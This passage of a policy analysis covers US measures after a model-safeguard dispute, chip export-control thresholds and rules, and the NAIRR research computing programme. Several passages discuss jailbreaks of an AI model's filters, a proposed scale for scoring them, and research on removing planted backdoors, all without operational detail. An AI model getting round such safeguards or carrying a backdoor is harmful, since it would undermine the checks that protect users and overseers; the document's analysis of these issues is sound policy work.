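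The government would do better to publish the procedure and sample questions, as examination boards do, and keep the live questions classified. It could also publish a yearly count of the models it examined and the changes it asked for. Outside experts with security clearances could check that the secret tests measure what officials think they measure. These steps would not satisfy people who want full disclosure, but they would let a court or a senator judge whether officials had followed their own rules.

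### Ways to limit users, and how they fail

The June directive sorted users by nationality. Officials could also ask providers to check identities, admit only approved users, or delay the public release. The method that ended the dispute, shown in the fifth row of the table, restricts what the model will answer, not who may use it.

| Option | Rival state using false accounts | Criminal at home | Allied security researcher |
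|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality rule | Little effect without identity checks | No effect | Loses access |
| Identity checks | Higher cost; front companies still get in | Deters some | Keeps access after paperwork |
| Approved-user list | Mostly kept out | Mostly kept out | Often missing from the list |
| Delayed release | Has to wait | Has to wait | Has to wait, unless a partner |
| Filters on answers | Blocked until someone finds a bypass | Blocked until someone finds a bypass | Loses some legitimate uses |

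Providers usually can't apply a nationality rule because they know only a user's email address and payment card. Even a provider that checked passports would miss many users, because companies build models into their own tools. A request may come from a sales program or a coding assistant used by an employee in another country. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised clients to trace every such connection, including tools that automatically switch to the newest model. The rule also damages the American AI exports that the Action Plan is meant to encourage. Lawfare reported that soon after the shutdown, Japan's Sakana was advertising a model with “frontier capability without the risk of export controls”, and it expects the loss of trust abroad to be hard to repair.

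Distillers use fraudulent accounts, which identity checks would make more expensive by requiring a real document for each one. Resellers and people using borrowed identities would still get through, and a provider with hundreds of millions of users would end up holding a huge store of personal documents that could be stolen. The provider would also learn who a customer is but not what the customer intends. It makes more sense to require identity checks only for risky functions, such as finding exploitable flaws in other people's software, and for unusually heavy use.

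Approved-user lists are the strictest option that keeps a model in use, and they suit a system like Mythos 5 that few people need. However, large companies with offices in Washington are the easiest to choose, and a volunteer who maintains software that many banks use may be left out. When officials approve customers individually, as they did with GPT-5.6, they can also reward friends. In a policy essay published days before the June letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for protection against political favouritism. Published criteria and a written reason for each refusal would reduce these problems somewhat.

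Delay gives defenders time if they get the model first and know what to do with it, but it does not guarantee that testers will find the important problems. Anthropic's staff and outside testers attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before its release, but Amazon's report still reached the government within three days of the launch. Delaying one company's model also achieves little when several other models can do the same things, and it gives foreign competitors a month to catch up.

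Filters don't affect most customers, and the provider can change them in a day. However, they can block legitimate use. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block many harmless requests about security, and users complained. A determined attacker will still sometimes get past them, so a government needs a way to decide which failures matter. Anthropic has proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score close to zero on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same, and fairly high on the last two, because it was little more than a plain request. A company should not write the scale that a regulator uses to judge it, but the first criterion is a good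 one for officials to adopt because anyone with access to the weaker models can check the score.

For most models, filters and cross-account fraud monitoring should be enough. Identity checks can protect the riskier functions, and approved-user lists can cover a model for the few months when it is far ahead of all others. Rasser (2026) criticises the United States for lacking proportionate remedies of this kind in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. If a general cut-off is necessary, the government should give the provider time to separate its users, unless an attack is already under way.

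### Safety staff and outside testers in June

The directive covered the people most likely to find and fix the problem. From the evening of 12 June, foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff, except those with green cards, needed a licence to use the company's newest models. Rozenshtein warned that even a narrower control on the weights alone could keep out some of the researchers needed for the repair. Two weeks later, the second letter lifted the requirement for Anthropic's staff, but only for Mythos 5. The company had to finish work on Fable 5's disputed safeguards under the original restriction.

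The ban also restricted outside testing. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but as a foreign government body it would have needed a licence to test the repaired version, even though Britain is a close ally. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation did examine the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that it found both extraordinarily strong. Independent researchers, American and foreign, lost their accounts. More than 100 cybersecurity specialists protested that the ban was obstructing legitimate defensive work, according to Cyber Security News (2026). When the model became available again, Anthropic opened a public programme through which researchers could report new jailbreaks.

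Commerce had no technical obstacle to exempting these people on the first day. The second letter exempted staff and named partners within two weeks, and Commerce could have prepared the wording in advance. A standing exemption should cover the developer's own employees, allied governments' testing institutes and a register of independent researchers who already report flaws responsibly. The developer would also need a separate, logged service for them, so that it could close the public one without locking out the people investigating the problem.

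## Limiting chips and rented computing power

Chips are easier to withhold than anything else a strategy covers. Unlike a model, which anyone can copy, a chip must be manufactured, and few firms can make the advanced ones. Nvidia and AMD design most of the AI chips sold outside China, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds the processor, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. All these firms depend on American technology, so US rules can reach chips that never pass through the United States. Officials can also count chips, which makes quotas possible.

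These advantages mostly end once a chip is delivered. The buyer can resell it or rent it out over the internet, and BIS cannot directly observe either. Manufacturers can also design chips that fall just under the government's limits.

### How BIS measures a chip

BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP, which combines the speed of its calculations with their precision. The basic step in AI computing is to multiply two numbers and add a third. The formula is:

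TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bits in each number)

The formula includes a factor of 2 because it treats multiplication and addition as separate operations. Manufacturers' advertised speeds already include both, so multiplying the advertised speed by the number of bits gives the same result. BIS does not count the doubled figure that Nvidia often advertises, which assumes that many of the numbers are zero. If a chip can work at several precisions, the highest result applies.

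Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or about 15,800. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, performs 148 trillion, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368.

An exporter needs a licence to send China any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and the H200 has more than three times that. A lower band covers most chips with a TPP of 2,400 or more, as well as chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) is at least 3.2. The National Law Review explains that BIS added the density test to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a banned one. The H20 has an area of about 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density of about 2.9. It fell below the 2,400 limit by just over 1% and below the density limit by about a tenth.

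TPP does not measure memory speed, which matters a lot for running a finished model. The H20 had fast memory, and in April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the chip, even though its TPP was below the limit.

### From October 2022 to the H200

Restrictions that stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China became public on 1 September 2022. The Biden administration issued the full rule on 7 October, and CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* calls it a landmark in US-China relations. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* argues that officials underestimated how far a laboratory could get with large numbers of weaker chips, and that they relied too much on limiting interconnect speed, the rate at which chips pass data to each other. Nvidia soon sold China the H800, essentially its best chip with slower connections.

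In October 2023 BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the interconnect test and introduced the TPP and density limits. BIS also began to require licences for sales to companies headquartered in Macau or in any of the about two dozen countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The rule applied wherever the buyer was, so selling to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia required a licence too. In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, with a "presumption of denial", meaning that an exporter may apply for a licence but should expect a refusal.

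The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, formally BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, went much further and set quotas for most of the world. Eighteen close allies could buy freely. Most other countries, including Poland, Switzerland, India and Singapore, were each capped at 790 million TPP (total processing performance) for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H200s. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H200s a year for each customer, did not count towards the cap, and approved data-centre operators could exceed the ordinary limits. The quotas had the advantage of limiting how many chips could reach a transit country and be smuggled onward. But they treated friendly governments as suspects, and industry and US partners protested.

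The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, but it left the text in the regulations. The rule had moved part of the 2023 headquarters requirement into a new section, so exporters could not tell whether that requirement had lapsed as well. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS said on 31 May 2026 that the requirement still applied. A company that sold chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad in the meantime may have broken the law without realising it. When a government drops a control, it should publish on the same day which requirements still apply.

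Meanwhile the administration had relaxed the limits on China itself. A rule in the Federal Register (2026), in force since 15 January, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. These limits let in the H200 and AMD's MI325X but not the newest chips. The exporter has to certify that:

- the sale will not delay any order from an American customer;
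- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what customers in the United States have received;
- the buyer will screen remote users and keep out unauthorised ones;
- an independent American laboratory will test samples before they leave the country.

The first two conditions protect American buyers' supply, which has little to do with the Chinese army. Under the second, if American customers had bought a million H200s, China could receive 500,000, ten times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed Poland over three years.

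The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. The presumption of denial remained for a Chinese company's data centre in Singapore, so on paper the company had a better chance of getting H200s in Shanghai. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warns that the sales will help China build better models and that the licence conditions are hard to enforce.

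### The rule of November 2026

The current rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. BIS now writes "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because of an executive order, so searches of the text may need the new term.

An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre abroad that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. Significant means more than 12 million TPP in total, in one data centre or several that operate as one. That is about 760 H200s, at 15,800 TPP each. Running at a third of their top speed for three months, those chips would perform about 2 × 10^24 operations, a fiftieth of the 10^26 that American and Chinese officials have used to identify the largest models. A Chinese tenant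 just under the limit therefore could not train such a model there in any reasonable time.

The tenant could still run a large model for many users. It might also rent just under the limit at several unconnected data centres. That would help little with training, because the chips must exchange data constantly, but a company can easily divide its customers among sites. BIS says it wants to limit both training and running models, but the threshold is much better suited to limiting training.

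The rule also applies after delivery. If a data centre in Malaysia bought its chips for local customers and later takes on a large Chinese tenant, its owner needs a licence. Data centres that already had such tenants have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster notes that the usual allowance for foreign products with a small American component does not apply, so putting the chips into a foreign-made server does not avoid the licence requirement.

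BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what shoppers and social media users see, because it considers them a smaller threat. The exemption will be hard to police because the same chips can be used for recommender systems and large language models, and ByteDance works on both. A data centre's owner would need to know what its tenant was running, which tenants usually keep private.

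Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS thinks present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. No licence is needed if the buyer has American headquarters or an American parent and the exporter reports the sales. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says these reports are monthly. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Singapore more easily than a Singaporean one. The exemption has some logic, since American courts can punish an American parent. But nationality is a crude proxy for good security, and the exemption gives American firms a commercial advantage that the governments concerned will notice.

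BIS also tightened its checks on chip factories and packaging firms and formally repealed the Diffusion Rule. It threatened import restrictions and a lower standing in the export-control system for countries that tolerate evasion.

### What prompted it, and how it reaches rented chips

Days before the rule appeared, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after admitting an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that she helped arrange $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal.

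The scandal probably influenced the timing more than the content, because the problem was years old. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how iFlyTek, a Chinese AI company, rented Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS will still have to enforce the rule.

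*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the new rule narrows BIS's old position on cloud computing without entirely reversing it. The rule controls the chip according to its end use. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers transfers within a foreign country as well as exports. The regulations define these transfers as changes in an item's end use or end user, so a new tenant can trigger the rule even if the chip doesn't move.

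The argument is reasonable, but a data centre's owner could object that the owner is the end user and has not changed, and that BIS told companies for years that such rentals were lawful. Morrison Foerster also calls some of what BIS says about past rentals "contestable". The reform act let BIS skip the usual notice and comment period, so the rule took effect before the public could comment on it. Comments are open until 19 January 2027.

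The same legal approach leaves a gap in the United States. Chips in a Virginia data centre have not left the country, so the new control does not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents them. The House's Remote Access Security Act would let BIS close this gap, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. Until something like it becomes law, a Chinese laboratory may find it legally simpler to rent from an American data centre than from a Malaysian one, though American officials can at least inspect the American one.

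### What the controls have achieved

Nobody knows how many chips reach China illegally. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) cites a Financial Times estimate that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced chips reached China in the three months after President Trump tightened the controls in 2025. At $30,000 to $40,000 each, that is roughly 25,000 to 33,000 chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. These figures are enough to show that smuggling matters, but the range is too wide for officials to judge whether enforcement is improving.

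It is also hard to say how much computing power China would have had without the controls. Chatham House put the American share of the world's AI supercomputer performance at about three-quarters in 2025. Successful controls would produce a large American share, but American companies also spent far more on data centres than anyone else.

In November 2026 Reuters reported delays at Z.ai and Moonshot, two of the leading Chinese developers. A chip shortage would cause delays, but laboratories also have delays for other reasons, and two companies are a small sample. Only four months earlier, Moonshot had published Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models, so even if the controls are working, they have not kept Chinese laboratories far behind.

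Critics argue that the controls backfire because scarcity forces Chinese engineers to become more efficient. Their usual example is DeepSeek, which reported training its V3 model in 2024 on only 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips and wrote code to work around the slow connections between them. Scarcity probably did encourage this work. But DeepSeek published its methods, so American laboratories can apply them to many more chips. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The example is also stronger evidence against the 2022 rule than against chip controls in general, because the H800 was legal when Nvidia sold it.

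A stronger objection is that the controls give Chinese companies a reason to buy Chinese chips. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made in China, although the controls were meant to hold Chinese factories at the less advanced 14 to 16 nanometres. China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, but the controls gave that industry customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

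On this evidence, chip controls probably limit how many users Chinese companies can serve and how many experiments they can run, but they have done less to limit the quality of the best Chinese models. An official who needs a lead of several years should not rely on chip controls to provide it.

### Sharing models while withholding hardware

Supporters of the Action Plan can argue that open models and tight chip controls are compatible, because a rival who downloads a model still needs hardware to run it.

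How much the controls matter depends on the use. Stored at one byte each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2,800 gigabytes, and an H200 holds 141, so one working copy needs about 20 H200s. Those chips total about 316,000 TPP, under 3% of what a Chinese company can rent abroad without triggering the new rule. An intelligence service or a well-funded criminal group could easily get that many, and one copy can answer many requests at once. Serving a hundred million people, or running thousands of agents day and night, takes far more chips. The controls therefore have some effect on a rival's economy and army but almost none on misuse.

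Publishing a model also gives away some of what the chip controls protect. A customer renting just under the 12 million limit would need over a year to perform 10^25 training operations, but could download within hours a model already trained with that many. An official who defends a release because rivals lack chips should check how many chips BIS has recently licensed for sale to them. Otherwise one office may approve chip sales to rivals while another assumes they lack chips.

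Chip controls may also have encouraged openness in China. If a shortage of chips is an important reason Chinese developers publish their weights, American controls have contributed to the supply of Chinese open models that worried officials in 2025 and 2026. In that case, looser controls might lead some Chinese laboratories to keep their models private.

Chatham House thinks the Action Plan assumes that partner countries will lack the money, infrastructure and skilled people to use even powerful open models widely, and so will buy complete American packages. A company in Jakarta can download an American open model freely, but an exporter now needs a licence to send the company the chips to run it at scale. If the United States wants open models to win influence abroad, delays in licensing chips to the countries it hopes to influence will work against that aim, particularly if Huawei can deliver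 sooner.

### Research groups that now need a licence

BIS's summary of the November rule lists exclusions for American-owned buyers and recommender systems but none for research. Singapore has a government-backed AI Safety Institute, and universities in all five countries do AI research. If one of these institutions wants to buy H200s to study what happens inside a model, its supplier now needs a licence, even for a few dozen chips. The Diffusion Rule, which many people thought too strict, would not have counted an order that small against the quota. Exporters also need licences to sell to other countries that BIS considers sensitive, such as the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, so research groups there face the same licensing delay.

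Most of these groups can rent computing power from an American cloud company, which may have a data centre in the same city. That is enough for much safety research, including most work on published models. Renting is less suitable for an institute that wants to test a dangerous model on machines that no outside company controls. Researchers working on the chips themselves, for example on the location checks that the Action Plan recommends, need physical access to the hardware.

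The rule is milder for Chinese safety researchers who rent computing power abroad, because most academic projects need far fewer than 760 H200s. However, a data centre may refuse all Chinese customers to avoid the trouble of checking them. BIS could discourage this by stating that a university using a small number of chips does not endanger the data centre's own supply.

BIS could also exempt purchases by universities and government testing institutes in the five countries, up to about a million TPP, or 63 H200s, a year. That is enough to run Kimi K3 and study it closely, but far too little to train a rival. The exemption should require buyers to report each year where the chips are and to allow inspections, since a smuggler could otherwise use a friendly laboratory as a front. Institutes that want the exemption have until 19 January to ask for it.

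## Building public computing for research

Most university researchers could not afford enough advanced chips for a large AI experiment, even if no one needed a licence to buy them. Some governments therefore lend researchers computing power. The main American programme, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), has to serve researchers across the country without giving rivals the computing power that chip controls deny them.

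Congress asked for a plan in 2020, and a task force of 12 experts from government, universities and private organisations delivered it in January 2023. That plan, the NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), estimated the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. NSF began with a much smaller pilot, which opened in January 2024 and relied on existing supercomputers and gifts from companies. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*, but it continued while NSF looked for an organisation to run a permanent version.

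NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), a call for bids numbered NSF 25-546, sets the terms for operating the NAIRR. On 1 September 2026, NSF announced that the San Diego Supercomputer Center would run the NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The award is $35 million over five years, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). That is $7 million a year, about an eighth of the $55–65 million the task force thought the operator would need annually.

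### Who may apply

The task force wanted NAIRR to serve people based in the United States or affiliated with American universities, non-profits, start-ups and small businesses. The pilot is slightly stricter, requiring everyone on a project to work through an eligible organisation physically in the United States (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026, *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*). Citizenship matters only for a few machines. A Chinese doctoral student at Ohio State can therefore use most of NAIRR, but an American professor at the University of Toronto is ineligible.

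Federal, state, local and tribal agencies can also apply, as can start-ups and small businesses with federal grants, according to Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*. Applicants must use an institutional email address. This rule is easy to enforce because universities already know who their staff and students are, but it shuts out independent researchers, including people who find flaws in AI models in their spare time.

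### Who supplies the machines

NAIRR is a federation in which many organisations run the machines and one office coordinates access. The task force wanted federal agencies to spend $750 million on new machines every two years and to use each machine for six years. Without that money, the pilot borrowed time on supercomputers that NSF and the Department of Energy (DOE) already supported, and companies donated more. NSF lists donations including $24 million in computing from Nvidia and $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft. Antypas (2025) reports in *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* that by the end of March 2025, 266 projects were using machines or services from federal agencies and 172 were using those from industry, with some using both. Antypas, who ran that office, concluded that the partnership offered a much richer choice than public machines alone.

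Gifts can stop, though, and in January 2026 the pilot listed the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "on pause". Donors can also choose which research they support. Anthropic offered access to its Claude model to ten researchers working on climate change, and OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluation and the effects of AI on society.

The call for bids bars the operations centre from buying or running the machines that researchers use, and from holding competitions for new suppliers. The ban on competitions is useful because San Diego and Texas both supply machines to NAIRR, and each would otherwise be judging its own competitors. It also means that the centre itself cannot enlarge NAIRR, so more computing power has to come from federal agencies or donors.

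### What users disclose and publish

A research application is up to three pages long and explains the project's aim and how the team calculated the computing time it needs. Michael and Middelkoop (2025), in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, advise applicants to name every team member, including students, and to declare export-controlled code, proprietary data and private health information. Applicants need to state citizenship only for restricted federal facilities.

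Companies see some of this information. A committee with a representative from every supplier matches approved projects to machines. Applicants who want only government-funded machines can ask to stay hidden from the other suppliers, but those who want a company's model cannot. A team planning to expose weaknesses in a company's model may therefore have to tell the company first.

NSF publishes each project's lead researcher, abstract and awarded resources, and the team must make its results openly available. Rivals without access to the facility can therefore still read its results. The United States still gains trained people and early experience with the methods, and the duty to publish helps projects keep their status as fundamental research. But the pilot's guidance for applicants mentions no exception for results that would be dangerous to release. NSF should add a narrow one and agree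 on it with the team before the award, which is also when Directive 189 requires agencies to decide on classification.

### Keeping sensitive data apart

The task force proposed two zones with different security rules. NAIRR-Open would follow the practices of open science, with one login for all its machines. NAIRR-Secure would hold legally protected data, such as medical records, in closed computing environments. The task force based the safeguards partly on the "Five Safes", a checklist covering projects, people, settings, data and outputs.

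The pilot kept this division. The University of Arizona (2025) describes an open track under NSF and a secure track under the National Institutes of Health and DOE. The secure track protects privacy and does not host classified work. It has grown slowly. After the first year, Antypas reported demand for more secure machines, but in January 2026 the pilot's list of about 20 federally supported systems included only one secure enclave, for statistical analysis of federal data.

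### Who checks the users

At least two peer reviewers judge whether a proposal is feasible and needs the machines. The supplier then sets up the accounts, and each supplier has its own privacy and security arrangements, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A user who fails the checks at one computing centre might therefore pass those at another.

The call for bids requires the operations centre to set security requirements for users, partners and machines. The centre's first detailed plan was due three months after the award, around the beginning of December 2026. The plan should concentrate on protecting accounts. In May 2020 attackers used stolen university logins to break into supercomputers in several European countries, in some cases to mine cryptocurrency. Passport checks would not have stopped the attackers, because the accounts belonged to legitimate users.

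### The country clause in H.R. 2385

The CREATE AI Act, H.R. 2385, would establish NAIRR in law if NSF's director found the pilot successful. The current text is in the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026). To qualify for NAIRR, an institution "may not operate within a foreign country of concern". Existing law defines those countries as China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and any others the State Department adds.

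The clause restricts where institutions operate, not the nationality of their users, so a Chinese student at an eligible American university would still qualify. A separate provision requires researchers, educators and students to be based in the United States, but the text does not specify whether they could log in while visiting Beijing. The text also does not exclude an American start-up with a Chinese owner if it meets the other conditions.

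The clause could also exclude more people than intended. New York University has a degree-granting campus in Shanghai. If "operate within" covers that campus, the whole university might lose access, including staff in New York. On a narrower reading, the university would lose access only at its Shanghai campus. Congress could remove the doubt by barring use of NAIRR from within those countries and by institutions that their governments or companies control.

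Other parts of the bill limit access. The operator could hire only American citizens, nationals or permanent residents to staff NAIRR, so a foreign student could use the machines but not work on the help desk. NSF could charge for use beyond a free tier, which would favour richer universities. The bill also sets no budget.

The committee approved the bill by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June 2026. House Science Committee records show one change to the substitute text, on making NAIRR's resources work together. LegiScan's *US HB2385* (2025) still listed that vote as the latest action at the start of September, so neither chamber had passed the bill by then. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

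### How much computing power an award provides

The pilot has grown steadily. The Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) announced the first 35 projects that May. By February 2025 the number was more than 250, according to *One Year In* by OpenMined, a non-profit partner. That April, Antypas reported 350 approved projects from more than 600 requests. NSF reported over 400 research teams in September 2025 and over 800 projects on 1 September 2026. Bruch's figure of about 900 for the same period also includes educators.

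These counts do not show how much computing each project received. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, estimated in August 2024 that the pilot's machines could together perform 3.77 × 10^18 operations a second, about as many as 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That makes 7.5 × 10^14 operations a second for each chip. In an hour, one H100 performs:

7.5 × 10^14 × 3,600 = 2.7 × 10^18 operations

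A training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in the American and Chinese rules on model weights, would therefore take about 37 million H100-hours. Published awards are far smaller. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* describes an award of 5,000 hours to the Nobel laureate David Baker to train AI on biological interactions. The University of Utah reports that its researchers received 20,000 hours to test ways of shrinking language models. Michael and Middelkoop's example of an excellent application is for 50,000 hours on GPUs (the H100 is a GPU), plus time on another type of chip. Voltage Park's *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025) describes an offer of a million H100-hours for all its projects together.

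The table counts every hour as one H100 at full speed.

| Computing time | Operations | Compared with a run of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 hours (Baker's award) | 1.35 × 10^22 | 1/7,400 |
| 20,000 hours (Utah's award) | 5.4 × 10^22 | 1/1,850 |
| 50,000 hours (example application) | 1.35 × 10^23 | 1/740 |
| 1 million hours (Voltage Park's whole gift) | 2.7 × 10^24 | 1/37 |
| All awards that CSET counted in 2024 | 3.2 × 10^24 | 1/31 |
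| Nearly 100 million hours (all requests by February 2025) | 2.7 × 10^26 | 2.7 times as much |

The first two rows probably overstate the awards, because those teams used machines with older chips. In their example, Michael and Middelkoop treat an H100 as about twice as fast as the A100s on such machines, which would put Utah's award nearer 1/3,700. But if an "hour" in an announcement means an hour on a server with several chips, the award was several times larger.

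The computing time requested in the pilot's first year was less than the amount needed for three of the largest training runs. CSET calculated that the time awarded by mid-2024 could have trained a model like GPT-3.5 once, but not GPT-4. About 87% of the pilot's capacity then came from one supercomputer, Summit, which was due to close that October. By January 2026 the federally supported machines on NAIRR's list had about 1,360 H100-class chips, which NAIRR shares with other users. That is less than twice the roughly 760 H200s that a Chinese company can rent in one foreign data centre without the owner needing a licence.

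### Genesis and EuroHPC

DOE is building a system for both open and secret work. In November 2025, President Trump's executive order on the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI, directed the department to combine its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in one American Science and Security Platform. The order covers both scientific discovery and national security, and set a target of a first working demonstration within 270 days, by late August 2026. It calls for strict vetting of outside users and compliance with classification and export-control rules, but also for officials to look for opportunities to work with foreign scientists.

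Sharing equipment this way could save money, and a materials scientist might benefit from data that a weapons laboratory collected. But when one platform serves both groups, its managers have a reason to apply the stricter rules to everyone. Bruch reports that the deputy head of the operations centre described NAIRR and Genesis as aligned, but quotes no plan to merge them. If the two start sharing logins or data, NSF should state in writing that NAIRR's open machines keep their own access rules.

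The EU provides computing time through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which buys supercomputers together with European governments. Its 2021 regulation requires users to live or be established in an EU member state or in another country that has joined certain EU research or digital programmes. A Chinese student at a German university can use the machines, as a Chinese student in Ohio can use NAIRR. Unlike NAIRR, EuroHPC also admits institutions in partner countries such as Norway. This works because Norway already belongs to the EU's research programme and has accepted its rules. The United States could offer the same terms to selected allies, starting with those whose governments run AI testing institutes.

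### One system, two systems or vouchers

A government can provide researchers with computing power by building one system with several security levels, running two separate systems, or giving them vouchers for private cloud services.

| Design | How it leaks | Whom it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| One system with tiers | A stolen login or misfiled dataset in the open tier may expose the protected one | Foreign students and small universities, if managers apply the strictest vetting to everyone |
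| Two separate systems | Researchers copy protected data to the open system because it is easier to use | Researchers without clearance for the secure system, and projects that need both |
| Vouchers for private clouds | Companies check customers differently, and a user can lend an account | Researchers whose supplier withdraws or dislikes their project |

Vouchers are the quickest of these designs to introduce and the only one that gives researchers the strongest closed models. But they make research dependent on companies, as the pilot's paused clouds show. Running two systems costs more, because the government has to pay for some equipment twice and staff have to check whatever moves between them. It is still the best way to separate classified work from open science, because a mistake on the open side exposes nothing secret. The open programme can still include a secure enclave for medical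 records and use small vouchers for models it cannot run itself.

The government can be fairly relaxed about who uses the open system. A Chinese company that won 50,000 H100-hours with a fake project would gain only as much computing as it can get in under three days from chips it rents abroad without a licence, so it has little reason to try. Protected data and access to closed models are more valuable to a rival, so officials should focus on checking who receives those.

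### Safety research on NAIRR

One of NAIRR's four goals is to "advance AI interpretability, security and trust." When the pilot opened, the *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions* put safety first, giving work on understanding models, resisting attacks and ensuring that models meet safety guarantees priority over other subjects. By September 2025, only the first of the six research priorities mentioned interpretability, security and trust, alongside AI methods for scientific discovery.

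NSF's announcements do not give the number of awards that serve each goal, so they don't show whether safety's share has fallen. Individual safety projects include one on removing backdoors (hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model), which Antypas gives as an example, and a Boston University project on interpreting models that handle both text and images, which is listed in AI Alliance's *NAIRR Deep Partnership Program*. The operations centre has to measure its success against all four goals and submit an updated plan for doing so six months after the award, around March 2027. Adding a yearly count of safety awards, and the hours each received, would take little work because NSF already publishes every abstract.

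An award is large enough for a lot of useful work. The open-weight Kimi K3 needs at least 35 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so 20,000 H100-hours would run one copy for nearly 24 days. That is long enough to test its safeguards thoroughly, though the model would occupy almost half of the 80 H100s on Purdue University's AI machine. Researchers who need to study a model's internal activity can also use the National Deep Inference Fabric, a separate NSF-supported service for inspecting and altering models with a trillion parameters.

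Training a model from scratch is harder. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens takes:

6 × 7 × 10^9 × 5 × 10^11 = 2.1 × 10^22 operations

That is about the scale of the *Deep Ignorance* experiments on filtering dangerous text out of training data. If the chips average 40% of their top speed, 20,000 H100-hours would cover one such model, but comparing filtered and unfiltered data takes at least two, so a team would need closer to 50,000 hours. Even then, it could not find out whether filtering works on a model trained with 10^26 operations. The pilot sets no upper limit on requests, and Antypas suggested that the largest projects might need consortia. Safety researchers could pool their applications to train one larger model for many teams to study.

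NAIRR provides computing time but no research money, so applicants have to bring their own grants. Government Executive reports that the NSF grants cancelled since April 2025 included some on detecting deepfakes. A team that loses its grant may keep its supercomputer hours but have no staff left to use them.

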